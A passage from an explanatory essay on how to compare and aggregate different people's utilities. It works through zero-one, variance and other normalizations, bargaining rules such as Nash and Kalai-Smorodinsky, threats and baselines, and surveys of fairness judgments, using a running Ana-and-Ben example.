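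An option nobody would defend can also set the bottom of the scale. In our example, everyone can agree to rule out B in favour of A. If we remove B, Ben's worst option becomes A, his range shrinks from 10 to 9, w falls to 0.9, and A and C tie. So A won only because the menu included B, which the group had no reason to choose. Arrow complained about this in 1951 and called the zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory".

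Gonczarowski and Segev avoid the problem by using only undominated options to set the scale. An option or lottery is undominated if no other is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. They score each person's worst undominated outcome 0 and her best 1, then average the scores across people. An option's inefficiency is the difference between its average and the highest average of any option.

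For Ana and Ben, the undominated outcomes are A, C and the lotteries between them. Ana's utilities still run from 0 to 10, but Ben's run from 1 to 10, so B scores slightly below zero for him after scaling.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Average | Inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −0.11 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

Removing B no longer changes anything. Gonczarowski and Segev prove that, apart from the choice of unit, this is the only measure that satisfies six conditions:

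- If everyone finds one option at least as good as another, and someone prefers it, it has lower inefficiency.
- People's names don't matter.
- The inefficiency of a lottery is the average inefficiency of its outcomes.
- Removing an option leaves the differences between the others unchanged, as long as the values of each person's best option and worst undominated outcome stay the same.
- Duplicating the whole situation, people included, leaves the differences unchanged.
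- In every situation, some option has an inefficiency of zero.

The result depends mostly on the fourth condition, a weak form of independence, because it singles out the two end points of each person's scale. Someone who doubts that these points should matter has no reason to accept the condition.

The measure also allows comparisons between different groups and decisions, which the ranking alone doesn't. Gonczarowski and Segev apply it to a common way of allocating things like dormitory rooms without money, in which people take turns, in random order, picking their favourite of what is left. They prove that no method that asks only for rankings and gives people no reason to lie can reduce the worst-case inefficiency by more than 28%.

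With two people, however, the measure always scores the two extremes equally. Ana's best undominated outcome is Ben's worst, and vice versa, so each extreme averages 0.5. The measure can only rank a compromise above them, such as an option that gives Ana 5 and Ben 6, which would average about 0.53. Adding or removing undominated options can still shift the scale and so change how the other options rank.

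### Mild preferences

Zero-one scaling gives more weight per unit to people who have less at stake. Peitler and Schlag illustrate this, without intending it as a criticism, with a firm that sells to students and adults. It can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

| | Separate prices | One price |
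|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Students' zero-one utility | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults' zero-one utility | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A single price is better in dollars. Peitler and Schlag scale the utilities over every price from the cost of production, which is zero here, upwards. If the product were free, students would get a surplus of $40,000 and adults $245,000, so each of these amounts is scaled to 1. After scaling, separate prices are better if the groups are the same size, with a score of 0.5 against 0.39 for a single price. A single price is still better if fewer than about 29% of the buyers are students.

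With groups of equal size, a dollar of students' surplus counts about six times as much as a dollar of adults' surplus. That may be right if students would pay less because they are poor. But the weighting would be the same if they had plenty of money and didn't much like the product.

In 1970 Amartya Sen raised the general objection that zero-one scaling counts a person who cares little about everything as much as one who cares greatly. Suppose all four options leave Ana fairly content, so that the whole distance from C to A feels half as large to her as the distance from B to C feels to Ben. Then w is 0.5 on the hedonic account and C does more good, but zero-one scaling still sets w to 1 and chooses A.

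Scaling by the setting solves part of this problem. Suppose Ana has a mild preference about the colour of a wall and Ben is allergic to one of the paints. Scaling by a menu of two colours gives their preferences equal weight. If the setting includes serious illness for each of them, Ana's preference takes up only a tiny fraction of her scale. But scaling by the setting doesn't help if serious illness would trouble Ana less than it would trouble Ben.

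Defenders can reply that choices between lotteries would never reveal such a difference, and Harsanyi thought we have no good reason to assume hidden differences between similar people. This reply is good if choices are our only evidence, but much weaker if we also have evidence about feelings, such as the expressions and satisfaction ratings discussed earlier, because zero-one scaling requires us to ignore that evidence.

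### Equal welfare or equal treatment

Whether Sen's objection succeeds depends on what we take the numbers to measure. If they measure welfare, and welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, the objection seems decisive. Hausman argued that they measure preference satisfaction, but he took the odd results as a reason to reject the view that welfare is preference satisfaction.

Most defenders of the rule make a weaker claim. Karni and Weymark write that their method treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They accept that their sum would generally not match an objective measure of well-being, if one existed. They think this may be an advantage, because a planner who followed such a measure would have to account for differences in people's capacity for well-being, which have no moral significance in their approach.

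So the argument for the rule is that it treats people equally, in the sense that each person's move from worst to best counts the same. We accept something similar in elections, where a voter who barely cares has as many votes as one who cares passionately. Range voting is an especially close parallel, since voters score each candidate from 0 to 1 and the highest total wins. For Ana and Ben, equal treatment is a reason to choose A whether or not A does more good.

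Equal treatment is a much weaker reason for this scaling in the kindergarten case, where setting each child's zero and one by the worst and best available options treats every child alike but lets one of them die. Equal ranges don't guarantee equal influence either, since someone whose options cluster at the two ends of her scale affects the totals more than someone whose options mostly lie in the middle.

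## Variance and other measures of spread

Zero-one scaling uses only the top and bottom of each person's scale. Ana's utilities are 10, 10, 2 and 0, all near the ends of her scale, while Ben's utility for D is nearer the middle of his. When w is 1, the average gap between two options is 6.3 for Ana and 5.8 for Ben, so she has slightly more influence over a typical choice. A planner who wants them to have an equal say might therefore equalize some measure of how widely each person's utilities spread over all the options.

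MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare six such measures. If we divide each person's utilities by their spread, then

w = Ben's spread ÷ Ana's spread.

| Measure of spread | Ana | Ben | w | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range: highest utility minus lowest | 10 | 10 | 1 | A |
| Max-mean: highest utility minus the mean | 4.5 | 5.75 | 1.278 | A |
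| Mean-min: the mean minus the lowest utility | 5.5 | 4.25 | 0.773 | C |
| Standard deviation: square root of the variance | 4.555 | 4.023 | 0.883 | C |
| Median deviation: average distance from the median | 4.5 | 3.75 | 0.833 | C |
| Mean difference: average gap between two options | 6.33 | 5.83 | 0.921 | A |

Ana's mean utility is 5.5, and her utilities for A, B, C and D differ from it by 4.5, 4.5, −5.5 and −3.5. The squares are 20.25, 20.25, 30.25 and 12.25, and their average, 20.75, is her variance. Ben's mean is 4.25, his differences are −3.25, −4.25, 5.75 and 1.75, and his variance is about 16.19. The standard deviations are the square roots of the variances, about 4.555 for Ana and 4.023 for Ben, so w is 4.023/4.555, or about 0.883. This is just below 0.9, so C wins.

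We get the same result by converting each utility into a standard score, which is the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the person's mean. Statisticians often use these scores to compare quantities measured in different units.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.988 | −0.808 | 0.180 |
| B | 0.988 | −1.056 | −0.068 |
| C | −1.207 | 1.429 | 0.222 |
| D | −0.768 | 0.435 | −0.333 |

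### The case against the range

When Sen criticised zero-one scaling in 1970, he pointed out that other rules are just as symmetrical. One sets each person's worst option to 0 and the sum of their utilities over all the options to 1. If everyone faces the same number of options, this is mean-min scaling. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli later asked why we shouldn't equalize the distance from the mean to the maximum instead. Both thought the choice between such rules was arbitrary. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that we can judge the rules by how well they give everyone an equal say.

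They reject Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives because those rules treat mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose one person's utilities for four options are 10, 10, 10 and 0, and another's are 0, 0, 0 and 10. Under max-mean scaling, their spreads are 2.5 and 7.5, so a unit of the first person's utility counts three times as much as a unit of the second's. Mean-min scaling reverses this. Neither person seems to deserve the extra weight, unless a rare disaster matters more than a rare triumph. The two rules also give very different values of w for Ana and Ben, because her mean is above the middle of her range and his is below.

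Range scaling treats mirror images alike, but it goes wrong when one person's options fall into two clusters and another's include a few outliers. Suppose there are 100 possible laws. Cleo scores 50 of them at 10 and the other 50 at zero. Raj scores one at 10, one at zero and the other 98 at 5. Their ranges are equal, so range scaling gives their units equal weight. But if we pick two laws at random, Cleo has ten units at stake about half the time, while Raj has anything at stake only about 4% of the time. The three other symmetrical measures all give Raj's units more weight than Cleo's, about 7 times as much with variance, 25 times with the mean difference and 50 times with the median deviation. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't think intuitions about cases can settle which of the three is right.

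One of their examples is about moral theories, the main subject of the article. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true might give each theory a probability and choose the option with the highest expected score. She then needs a common scale for the theories, just as a planner needs one for Ana and Ben. Ted Lockhart had proposed zero-one scaling for this, comparing it to giving every voter one vote.

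Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She is 1% confident in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range scaling, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she should tell the truth, even if her confidence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

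This is a strong objection to the claim that range scaling gives each theory an equal say. Similarly, if range scaling were applied to a very large group of people, one member who divides all options into the acceptable and the intolerable could outweigh thousands of others who each have something moderately important at stake.

### Distance from indifference

The article gives two formal arguments for variance. One starts from the fact that someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the result. We can reduce anyone's influence towards zero by shrinking their scale until their utilities are nearly equal. So we might measure a person's influence by how far their scaled utilities are from complete indifference.

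To measure this distance, we treat a person's utilities as the coordinates of a point, with one coordinate for each option. Ana's point is (10, 10, 0, 2). The points with all coordinates equal represent indifference, and they form a line. The nearest point on that line to Ana's is (5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5), where every coordinate is her mean. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between the two points is the square root of 83, or about 9.11. Ben's distance is the square root of 64.75, or about 8.05. For a fixed number of options, the distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalizing the distances means equalizing the variances.

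We can also measure distance by adding up the absolute differences between the coordinates. The nearest point of indifference is then at the person's median. The distances are 18 for Ana and 15 for Ben, and equalizing them gives median-deviation scaling. If we use only the largest difference, the nearest point is halfway between the person's best and worst utilities. Equalizing this distance gives range scaling, and here it is already 5 for both Ana and Ben.

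These three measures belong to an infinite family:

distance = (sum of |difference|^p)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives the median deviation, setting it to 2 gives the variance, and letting it grow without limit gives the range. Setting p to 3 makes w about 0.919, so A wins. The choice between A and C therefore depends on the exponent, which the idea of having a say does not determine.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord admit that ordinary distance isn't obviously the right measure. They note that it is the only member of the family that treats all directions in the space alike, but say that preferring one member to another may come down to "mathematical taste". In physical space, turning an object doesn't change its size, so it makes sense for a measure of length to treat all directions alike. But turning Ana's point would replace her utility for each option with a mixture of her utilities for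 several, and it isn't clear why that should leave her say unchanged.

### Equal voting power

The article's other argument is closer to what we ordinarily mean by influence. Political scientists define a voter's power as the chance that her vote decides an election if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. We can extend this idea to utilities by asking how likely Ana is to change the result if she joins with a very small weight and we know nothing about the rest of the group.

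A person can change the choice between two options only if other people are almost evenly balanced between them. The larger the gap between the two options on her scale, the larger the margin she can overturn, so her chance of changing the result is proportional to that gap. The sum of these chances over all pairs of options is proportional to her mean difference. So if Ana and Ben should have an equal chance of changing the result, w is 0.921 and A wins.

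MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think we should also consider how much a change is worth to the person who brings it about. Ana's chance of changing the result and her gain from changing it are both proportional to the gap between the options, so her expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. Her squared gaps over the six pairs of options add up to 332 and Ben's add up to 259, the same ratio as their variances. Equalizing Ana's and Ben's expected gains therefore gives variance scaling, with w at 0.883, and C wins.

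An obvious worry about this step is that we already need a common unit to say that Ana's expected gain equals Ben's. The article measures the gains in the same scaled units that we use to choose between the options, and it proves that only variance scaling is consistent with this requirement. If we measured the gains on zero-one scales instead, but still chose the weights that made them equal, w would be 259/332, or about 0.78. So the argument identifies the scaling that is consistent with this understanding of an equal say, but it doesn't show how much Ana's gains are worth compared with Ben's.

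Whether to count the size of the gains is also partly a matter of taste. Ordinary measures of voting power leave it out, usually because ballots don't show how much voters care. Here we know the relative sizes of each person's gains, and it would be odd to say that Ana has as much influence as Ben if she gets her way only on trivial matters. This seems a better reason to use variance than the geometric argument, and MacAskill and Ord also found the voting argument more compelling in their book with Krister Bykvist, *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

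The proof also assumes that we know nothing about the rest of the group. Any option must be as likely as any other to be the group's favourite, and the chance of an option appearing on the menu can't depend on what else is there. Real planners know more than this. In our example, the rest of Ana's group is Ben, and we know what he wants. Variance scaling gives Ana and Ben equal influence on average over all the groups they might have belonged to, but not necessarily over the choice between A and C.

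### How much each option counts

The variance is an average in which every option has so far counted equally. But it isn't always clear what a single option is, and listing the same option twice can change everyone's variance. Both the article and the book therefore use a measure over options, which is a set of weights that add up to 1. If we split an option into two versions that differ in no important way, we also split its weight between them, and the variance stays the same.

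The choice of weights can change the result. If B and C each have a weight of 0.4 and A and D each have 0.1, w rises from 0.883 to 0.962 and A wins. So we need a reason to prefer one set of weights. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest using the probabilities that a decision-maker, before she had any evidence, would give to facing different options. Those probabilities don't change as she learns more, so her scale doesn't shift from one decision to the next. But on some views of probability, they are just a fact about her psychology, and it is hard to see why that should determine how much Ana's interests count against Ben's.

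One advantage of the variance over the range is that it can be finite even if someone's utility has no upper or lower limit, provided that the extreme options have small enough weights.

The measure also matters a lot in Sophie's case. Suppose the absolutist theory divides options only into lies and everything else. If half the weight falls on lies, then on that theory lying is 2 standard deviations worse than any other option. If only one ten-thousandth of the weight falls on lies, it is 100 standard deviations worse, and Sophie's 1% confidence in the theory makes the expected loss from lying 1 standard deviation. So variance scaling limits the influence of people who see half of all options as intolerable, but gives a lot of influence to someone with a single rare concern. This may be acceptable, because such a person has no influence over anything else. But it means variance scaling doesn't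 reliably protect a group from fanatics.

### One decision or all decisions

As with zero-one scaling, we have to choose between scaling over the menu and scaling over the whole setting. MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both the article and the book, but the two works reach opposite conclusions about which to use.

The article favors scaling over the setting rather than the menu, partly because scaling over the menu produces cycles whichever measure of spread we use. When a menu has only two options, dividing by any of these measures makes the gap between them the same size for everyone, so the result is a majority vote, as with zero-one scaling.

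Even Ana and Ben get inconsistent results from menus of two options. They tie whenever they disagree, so the group is indifferent between A and C and between B and C, yet it prefers A to B.

The article's other reason is that some decisions matter more to one person than to another, and menu scaling can't reflect this. For example, whether someone tells a small lie may matter little on a utilitarian theory but matters a lot on a Kantian one.

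*Moral Uncertainty* tentatively prefers scaling over the menu because almost nobody could apply variance scaling over the setting, even roughly. Doing so requires knowing where an option falls among everything anyone could ever choose, which is very hard. The article concedes this difficulty, but it aims to say which choice is correct, not to provide a method people can use. The book also argues that if there is no fact about how two theories compare, there is no fact about which has more at stake in a decision, so menu scaling doesn't misrepresent the stakes.

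Menu scaling also lets options that would never win affect the result. D can't win at any value of w, but removing it from the menu raises w under variance scaling from 0.883 to 0.954 and changes the winner from C to A. The book considers two reasons to avoid such effects and finds neither compelling here. The first is that someone whose choices form a cycle might lose money by trading round it, but the book cites recent work that disputes this. The second is that voters might misreport their preferences to exploit the effects, but a moral theory can't do this, and a person who misstates what a theory implies deceives only herself.

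A planner who has to ask Ana and Ben what they want cannot give this second reply. With people, the case for scaling over the setting is therefore stronger than the book's argument against it suggests, although the practical difficulty remains.

### Whether people should have an equal say

Sepielli objected that we can't be unfair to a moral theory, and the book agrees that fairness is no reason to think two theories really are equal in spread. We can be unfair to a person, so in this respect equal say is a better principle for people than for theories.

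But theories and people also differ in ways that count against it. The article lists three things a scaling method might do. It might describe how people's utilities really compare. It might correct for real differences that would otherwise be unfair, as when a "utility monster" has preferences so strong that they would decide everything. Or it might provide a common scale where there is no fact about how people compare.

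The first is hard to believe when applied to people, since we have no reason to think that everyone's welfare varies equally across the options. Sen's objection that zero-one scaling exaggerates the stakes of people who care little also applies to variance scaling. The third is more plausible for moral theories than for people, because it is unclear what could make two theories comparable, while Ana and Ben both feel pain and we have some evidence about how much.

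That leaves the second, on which equal say is a political ideal, much like the equal treatment that Karni and Weymark defend. But if the aim is an equal say in public decisions, it matters which options we use to set the scale. Suppose the setting includes options that affect only Ana, and nine tenths of the variance in her utilities comes from her own diet, work and friends. After scaling, her preferences about public questions have only about a third of the spread of those of someone who cares only about public questions, so that person would have about three times as much influence over public policy as Ana. To avoid this, we would have to leave private matters out of the setting, and so decide which matters are private.

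People may also assign different probabilities to the same options, and so disagree about the measure. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord answer that this creates no new difficulty, because a planner already has to settle on one set of probabilities for everyone. John Broome had shown that if people disagree about probabilities, a collective ranking can't both be coherent and respect unanimous preferences.

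### Armstrong's tests

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, was less convinced by variance. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*, he lists conditions that a method for combining uncertain utilities might meet. Several are easy to satisfy: the result should change smoothly as the probabilities change, each utility function should have a scale that doesn't depend on the others, and relabelling the options should make no difference. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he compares five methods on conditions that only some of them meet.

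| Condition | Range | Max-mean | Mean-min | Variance | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing someone's preferences doesn't change their weight | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Listing an equivalent option twice changes nothing | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Learning an irrelevant fact before choosing changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A measure over options deals with duplicates, but it doesn't obviously help with irrelevant facts, which Armstrong considers a serious problem for variance. He scales utilities over complete plans, which state what to do in every situation that might arise. Suppose the group will face either our four options or a yes-or-no question worth 1.5 units to Ben and nothing to Ana, with equal probability. Over the eight possible plans, variance scaling makes w about 0.898, so the group plans to choose C if the four options come up.

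Suppose that, before choosing among the four options, the group will see whether the proposal is in black or blue ink, each equally likely. Nobody cares about the ink, but a plan can now depend on it, such as "A if it's black and C if it's blue", so there are 32 plans. In many of them, the two choices partly cancel out, which halves the variance from the four options. The variance from Ben's yes-or-no question stays the same, so his total variance shrinks by less than Ana's. As a result, w rises to 0.913, and the group plans to choose A. Under range scaling, w is 1.15 with or without the ink.

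This seems a more serious problem than the choice of exponent, because we could always add more irrelevant detail to the description of a situation. A defender of variance could answer that we should leave out facts nobody cares about, but Armstrong argues that we would then have to identify all of them before we could set the scale.

Range scaling, which Armstrong calls the dumbest of the methods, is the only one to meet all three conditions. He nevertheless preferred max-mean. The mean is what someone can expect from a plan picked at random, and the maximum is what they can expect from the best plan, so max-mean scaling gives everyone the same gain from moving from a random plan to the best one. He could see no similar reason to care about the worst plan, and worried that using it would invite extortion. In the comments, one reader thought range scaling let remote possibilities determine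 everything. Another pointed out that when there are too many plans to list, we can estimate a variance from a sample, but we can't reliably find the best or worst plan that way.

A commenter on Armstrong's list of conditions questioned whether we can freely relabel options, arguing that real outcomes differ in how achievable they are and that adding impossible outcomes that one person loves or hates shouldn't change anyone's weight. This objection applies to any method that scales utilities over a broad set of outcomes, including zero-one scaling.

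Armstrong later criticised the mean in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), arguing that it isn't clear what picking a plan at random means, and that a random plan may include options nobody would consider sensible. He proposes using a random dictator instead, which picks a person at random and gives them their favourite option. Ana likes A and B equally, but B is worse for Ben. If she would therefore pick A, the random dictator is a coin toss between A and C. On average it gives Ana 5 and Ben 5.5, which are 5 and 4.5 below their best. Equalizing these distances makes w exactly 0.9, so A and C tie. If Ana would pick B instead, w is 1 and A wins.

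This method ignores duplicate options and irrelevant facts, but it favours people who agree with the majority. Suppose nine people out of ten want one thing and the tenth wants the opposite. The random dictator gives the nine 90% of what they want, so each of them is 10% short of their best outcome, while the tenth person is 90% short. Equalizing these gaps gives each unit of a majority member's utility nine times the weight of a unit of the tenth person's, so together the nine outweigh the tenth by 81 to 1. Armstrong considered some ways to fix this, but all of them had problems with continuity, and he wasn't sure how much the flaw mattered.

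## Equal gains from a shared starting point

Armstrong's random dictator rule weights people by how far they fall short of their best outcome. Bargaining theorists instead usually measure up from a baseline, which is what each person gets if the group can't agree. They then look for an agreement that gives everyone equal gains over the baseline. At least three rules do this, and they differ in how they measure a gain.

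Suppose Ana and Ben each end up at 0 if they can't agree, so that their utilities are also their gains, and suppose they can agree on any lottery between A and C. If p is the chance of A, Ana's expected gain is 10p and Ben's is 10 − 9p. The rules are:

- Ehud Kalai's rule gives them the same absolute gain. This requires a common unit, so we have to know w before we can apply it. The condition is w × 10p = 10 − 9p.
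- The rule that Kalai proposed with Meir Smorodinsky gives them the same share of the most each could gain. Both could gain at most 10 here, so the condition is p = (10 − 9p)/10.
- John Nash's rule maximises the product of their gains, 10p × (10 − 9p).

| Rule | Chance of A | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai, w = 0.5 | 5/7 | 7.14 | 3.57 |
| Kalai, w = 1 | 10/19 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Kalai, w = 2 | 10/29 | 3.45 | 6.90 |
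| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 10/19 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Nash | 5/9 | 5.56 | 5.00 |

Doubling all of Ana's utilities doubles the product for every lottery, so the same lottery still has the highest product. It also doubles both her gain and the most she could gain, so her share of that maximum doesn't change. The last two rules therefore don't need w, but Kalai's rule does. As w rises, a planner who equalises gains gives Ana a smaller chance of A, because each unit she receives counts for more, whereas a planner who adds utilities favours A more.

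### Why multiply the gains?

Nash derived the product in 1950 from four conditions. The solution must not depend on anyone's scale, leave room for an improvement that everyone would accept, or change when we remove options that weren't chosen, and it must treat people alike if their situations are alike.

To apply his argument to Ana and Ben, we can divide Ana's gains by 5.56 and Ben's by 5, since their units are arbitrary. A then gives Ana 1.8 and Ben 0.2, C gives Ana 0 and Ben 2, and their gains add up to 2 in every lottery between A and C. Suppose another option, F, gives Ana 2 and Ben 0. With F available, their situations are alike, so they must each get 1. A lottery with a 5/9 chance of A and a 4/9 chance of C gives them that without using F. By the last condition, the solution stays the same if we take F away.

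Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected this last step. Ana could gain 2 with F available but only 1.8 without it, and they thought this should reduce her share. Their rule reduces it from 5.56 to 5.26 on her original scale. The rule resembles zero-one scaling, except that each person's scale starts at the baseline and the planner equalises the scaled gains instead of adding them.

They also pointed out that under Nash's rule, better prospects can make a person worse off. Suppose the options give Ana and Ben gains of 0 and 10, 7.5 and 7.5, or 10 and 0. Nash's rule gives them 7.5 each. Now add an option that gives Ana 10 and Ben 7. For any gain Ana gets, Ben can now get at least as much as before, yet Nash's rule picks the new option and his gain falls to 7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of them about 7.7. Ben seems to have a fair complaint against Nash's rule, but meeting it means letting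 an option nobody chooses affect the result.

### Letting the bargaining problem set the scale

In 1969 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to derive w from the bargaining problem itself. A planner who cares about efficiency would maximise the weighted sum of gains, and a planner who cares about equity would equalise the weighted gains. Shapley looked for a w at which the same outcome does both.

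The weighted sum is highest for C if w is below 0.9 and for A if w is above 0.9, and neither option gives the two people equal weighted gains. At exactly 0.9, every lottery between A and C has a weighted sum of 10. Nash's solution is the lottery with a 5/9 chance of A, which gives each person a weighted gain of 5.

This happens because a small move from the point where the product is highest leaves the product almost unchanged, so if Ana gives up 1% of her gain, Ben's rises by about 1%. Ana's gain is 5.56 and Ben's is 5, so one of her units trades for 0.9 of his. When her units are converted to his at that rate, the two gains are equal and no small move raises the weighted sum. Caradonna and Raines treat the logarithm of each person's gain as a common unit, which is another way to read the same rule as a sum.

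### Welfare or bargaining position

When the group moves probability from A to C, Ana loses 10 units for every 9 that Ben gains, which gives the ratio of 0.9. This ratio depends on which options are available, and it would be the same even if Ana felt everything a thousand times as strongly as Ben.

The starting point can also depend on who is more powerful. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to reduce suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. Each side scores 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so its baseline is its expected score without a deal, which equals its percentage chance of winning. Both can do better by compromising, because the welfarists could remove the animals that the ecologists care least about,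 such as insects, and keep some of every species. In Tomasik's formula, if the welfarists score a, the ecologists can score 100 − a²/100.

If each side has a 50% chance of winning, Nash's rule gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the welfarists have a 20% chance, it gives them about 33 and the ecologists about 89. Shapley's method therefore sets the weight of a unit of the welfarists' utility at about 1.22 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, although neither side's preferences have changed. Tomasik accepts this and writes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power".

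Nash's rule also tends to favour people who are less averse to risk. Suppose Ana, who has nothing, and Ben, who is rich, must agree on how to divide $100 or get none of it. Ana's utility is the square root of the dollars she gets, and Ben's is the number of dollars he gets. Nash's rule gives Ana about $33 and Ben about $67, because that split maximises the product of their utilities. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives her slightly more, about $38. Most people who thought about need would give her more than half.

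Sen made a similar objection in 1970. Unemployed workers may agree to terrible wages because they have no alternative, and correctly predicting that they will agree doesn't show that the agreement is fair. So Shapley's w seems to be good evidence about what people could agree on, but very poor evidence about who gains more.

### Baselines and threats

Each of these rules requires a baseline, and people can try to influence it. Suppose that if Ana and Ben can't agree, a random dictator decides, as in Armstrong's method. If Ana would choose A, the baseline is 5 for her and 5.5 for Ben. No lottery is better for both of them, so they stay at the baseline.

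But Ana could announce that she would choose B. She loses nothing by doing so, and it lowers Ben's baseline to 5. Nash's rule now gives A a chance of about 53%, with 5.28 for Ana and 5.25 for Ben. She gains 0.28 and he loses 0.25 because of a threat that she never has to carry out.

Larger threats change the division more. Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide $100, and each values every extra dollar as much as the last. Nash's rule gives them $50 each. If Ana could destroy $60 of Ben's savings at no cost to herself, the rule would give her $80 and him $20, since each would then be $80 above a baseline in which Ben has lost the $60.

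Nash extended his theory in 1953 to cover this by having both people choose their threats knowing how these will affect the agreement. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that such an agreement can leave someone worse off than if everyone had pursued their own interests without making threats, as happened to Ben above.

One remedy is to use that threat-free outcome as the baseline. This helps with two people, but with three, two may cooperate in a way that harms the third. Treutlein shows that sometimes no agreement can both leave everyone better off than this baseline and remove every subgroup's reason to break away. He suggests another baseline that guarantees stability, based on what people outside a breakaway group could do to it while still pursuing efficient plans for themselves.

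A planner can also rule that threats don't count. But then she has to decide what Ana and Ben are entitled to if they don't agree, which is a moral question. Using the status quo as the baseline doesn't avoid that question, because the status quo may be the result of earlier threats.

### Why a scale shouldn't pick the compromise

The strongest argument for starting from a baseline comes from work on cooperation between people with different values who can't communicate. The universe may be large enough to contain many distant agents who reason much as we do. On some theories of rational choice, we have a reason to take their values into account, because doing so is evidence that they are taking ours into account. Nobody can enforce such an arrangement, so it has to be worth joining.

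Treutlein proves that everyone in the arrangement must maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, or else they miss improvements that would benefit them all. Maximising the sum of everyone's normalised utilities would meet this condition, but he argues against it because it can leave some people worse off than they would be without the arrangement.

Suppose Ana and Ben get D if they don't cooperate, so the baseline is 2 for Ana and 6 for Ben. Zero-one scaling selects A, and Ben falls from 6 to 1. Variance scaling selects C, and Ana falls from 2 to 0. In each case, the one who loses should refuse to join. From the same baseline, both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule select a lottery with about a 32% chance of A, which gives Ana 3.2 and Ben 7.1.

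Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, makes the same objection with a millionaire and a beggar. If their preferences have equal weight, the millionaire has to spend half of his resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return. He adds that people who accept a scale because it favours them can't infer that the people it disadvantages will accept it too. He proposes choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain. This still requires comparing utilities, as he admits, but a mistake does less harm because everyone gains something even if the gains aren't equal.

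But weights alone may not achieve this. For Ana and Ben, no w makes the sum favour a lottery over both A and C. Treutlein therefore recommends choosing the outcome directly. He thinks Nash's solution could be a natural choice for people deciding independently, since it follows from simple and plausible conditions.

The time at which we measure the gains also matters. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two people will each press one of two buttons on a cake machine. One button gives some cake to the person who presses it, and the other gives 20% more cake to the other person. One person likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. They don't yet know which flavour the machine makes.

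Suppose a normal portion is worth 1 in a person's less preferred flavour and 2 in their preferred one. If each flavour is equally likely, selfish people expect 1.5 each. If they agree that whoever prefers the flavour gets all the cake, they expect 2.2 each. But once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the person who prefers strawberry gets nothing under this plan, when being selfish would have given them 1. If the two then decide to equalise their gains, they may send each other cake, which gives the strawberry lover 1.2 and the vanilla lover 2.4. People who always wait to learn the flavour before sharing the gains therefore average 1.8 each. Both people can expect more if they agree on the weights before they know the flavour and keep to them.

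These arguments are convincing when participation is voluntary, but much less so for a government, which can tax the millionaire without his consent. Someone who thinks the beggar has a claim to the money won't see the millionaire's refusal as an objection.

### What people judge fair

In *On Dividing Justly* (1984), Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados fairly between Jones and Smith. Both wanted the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body could extract 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, and Smith's could extract 50 from either. Of 163 people, 82% gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else, so that each got 800 milligrams. Only 2% gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, the division that produces the most vitamin in total.

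With milligrams as the common unit, Kalai's rule gives the popular answer whether the baseline is no fruit or an equal split. Nash's rule gives Jones all 12 grapefruit if the baseline is no fruit. If the baseline is an equal split, it gives Jones 9, the answer that 8% chose.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then gave 122 other people a version about tastes. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and nothing for avocados, and Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The numbers had the same proportions as in the needs version, but only 28% gave Jones 8 grapefruit, and 35% gave him all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados. People's answers evidently depended on whether the numbers represented needs or tastes, so no rule that uses only the numbers can reproduce both patterns.

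*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared the sum and the Nash product more directly. Participants imagined a health department choosing between three proposals that affected three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise". In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, and another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the second has a far higher product. Other scenarios used days of waiting, travel time or years of life.

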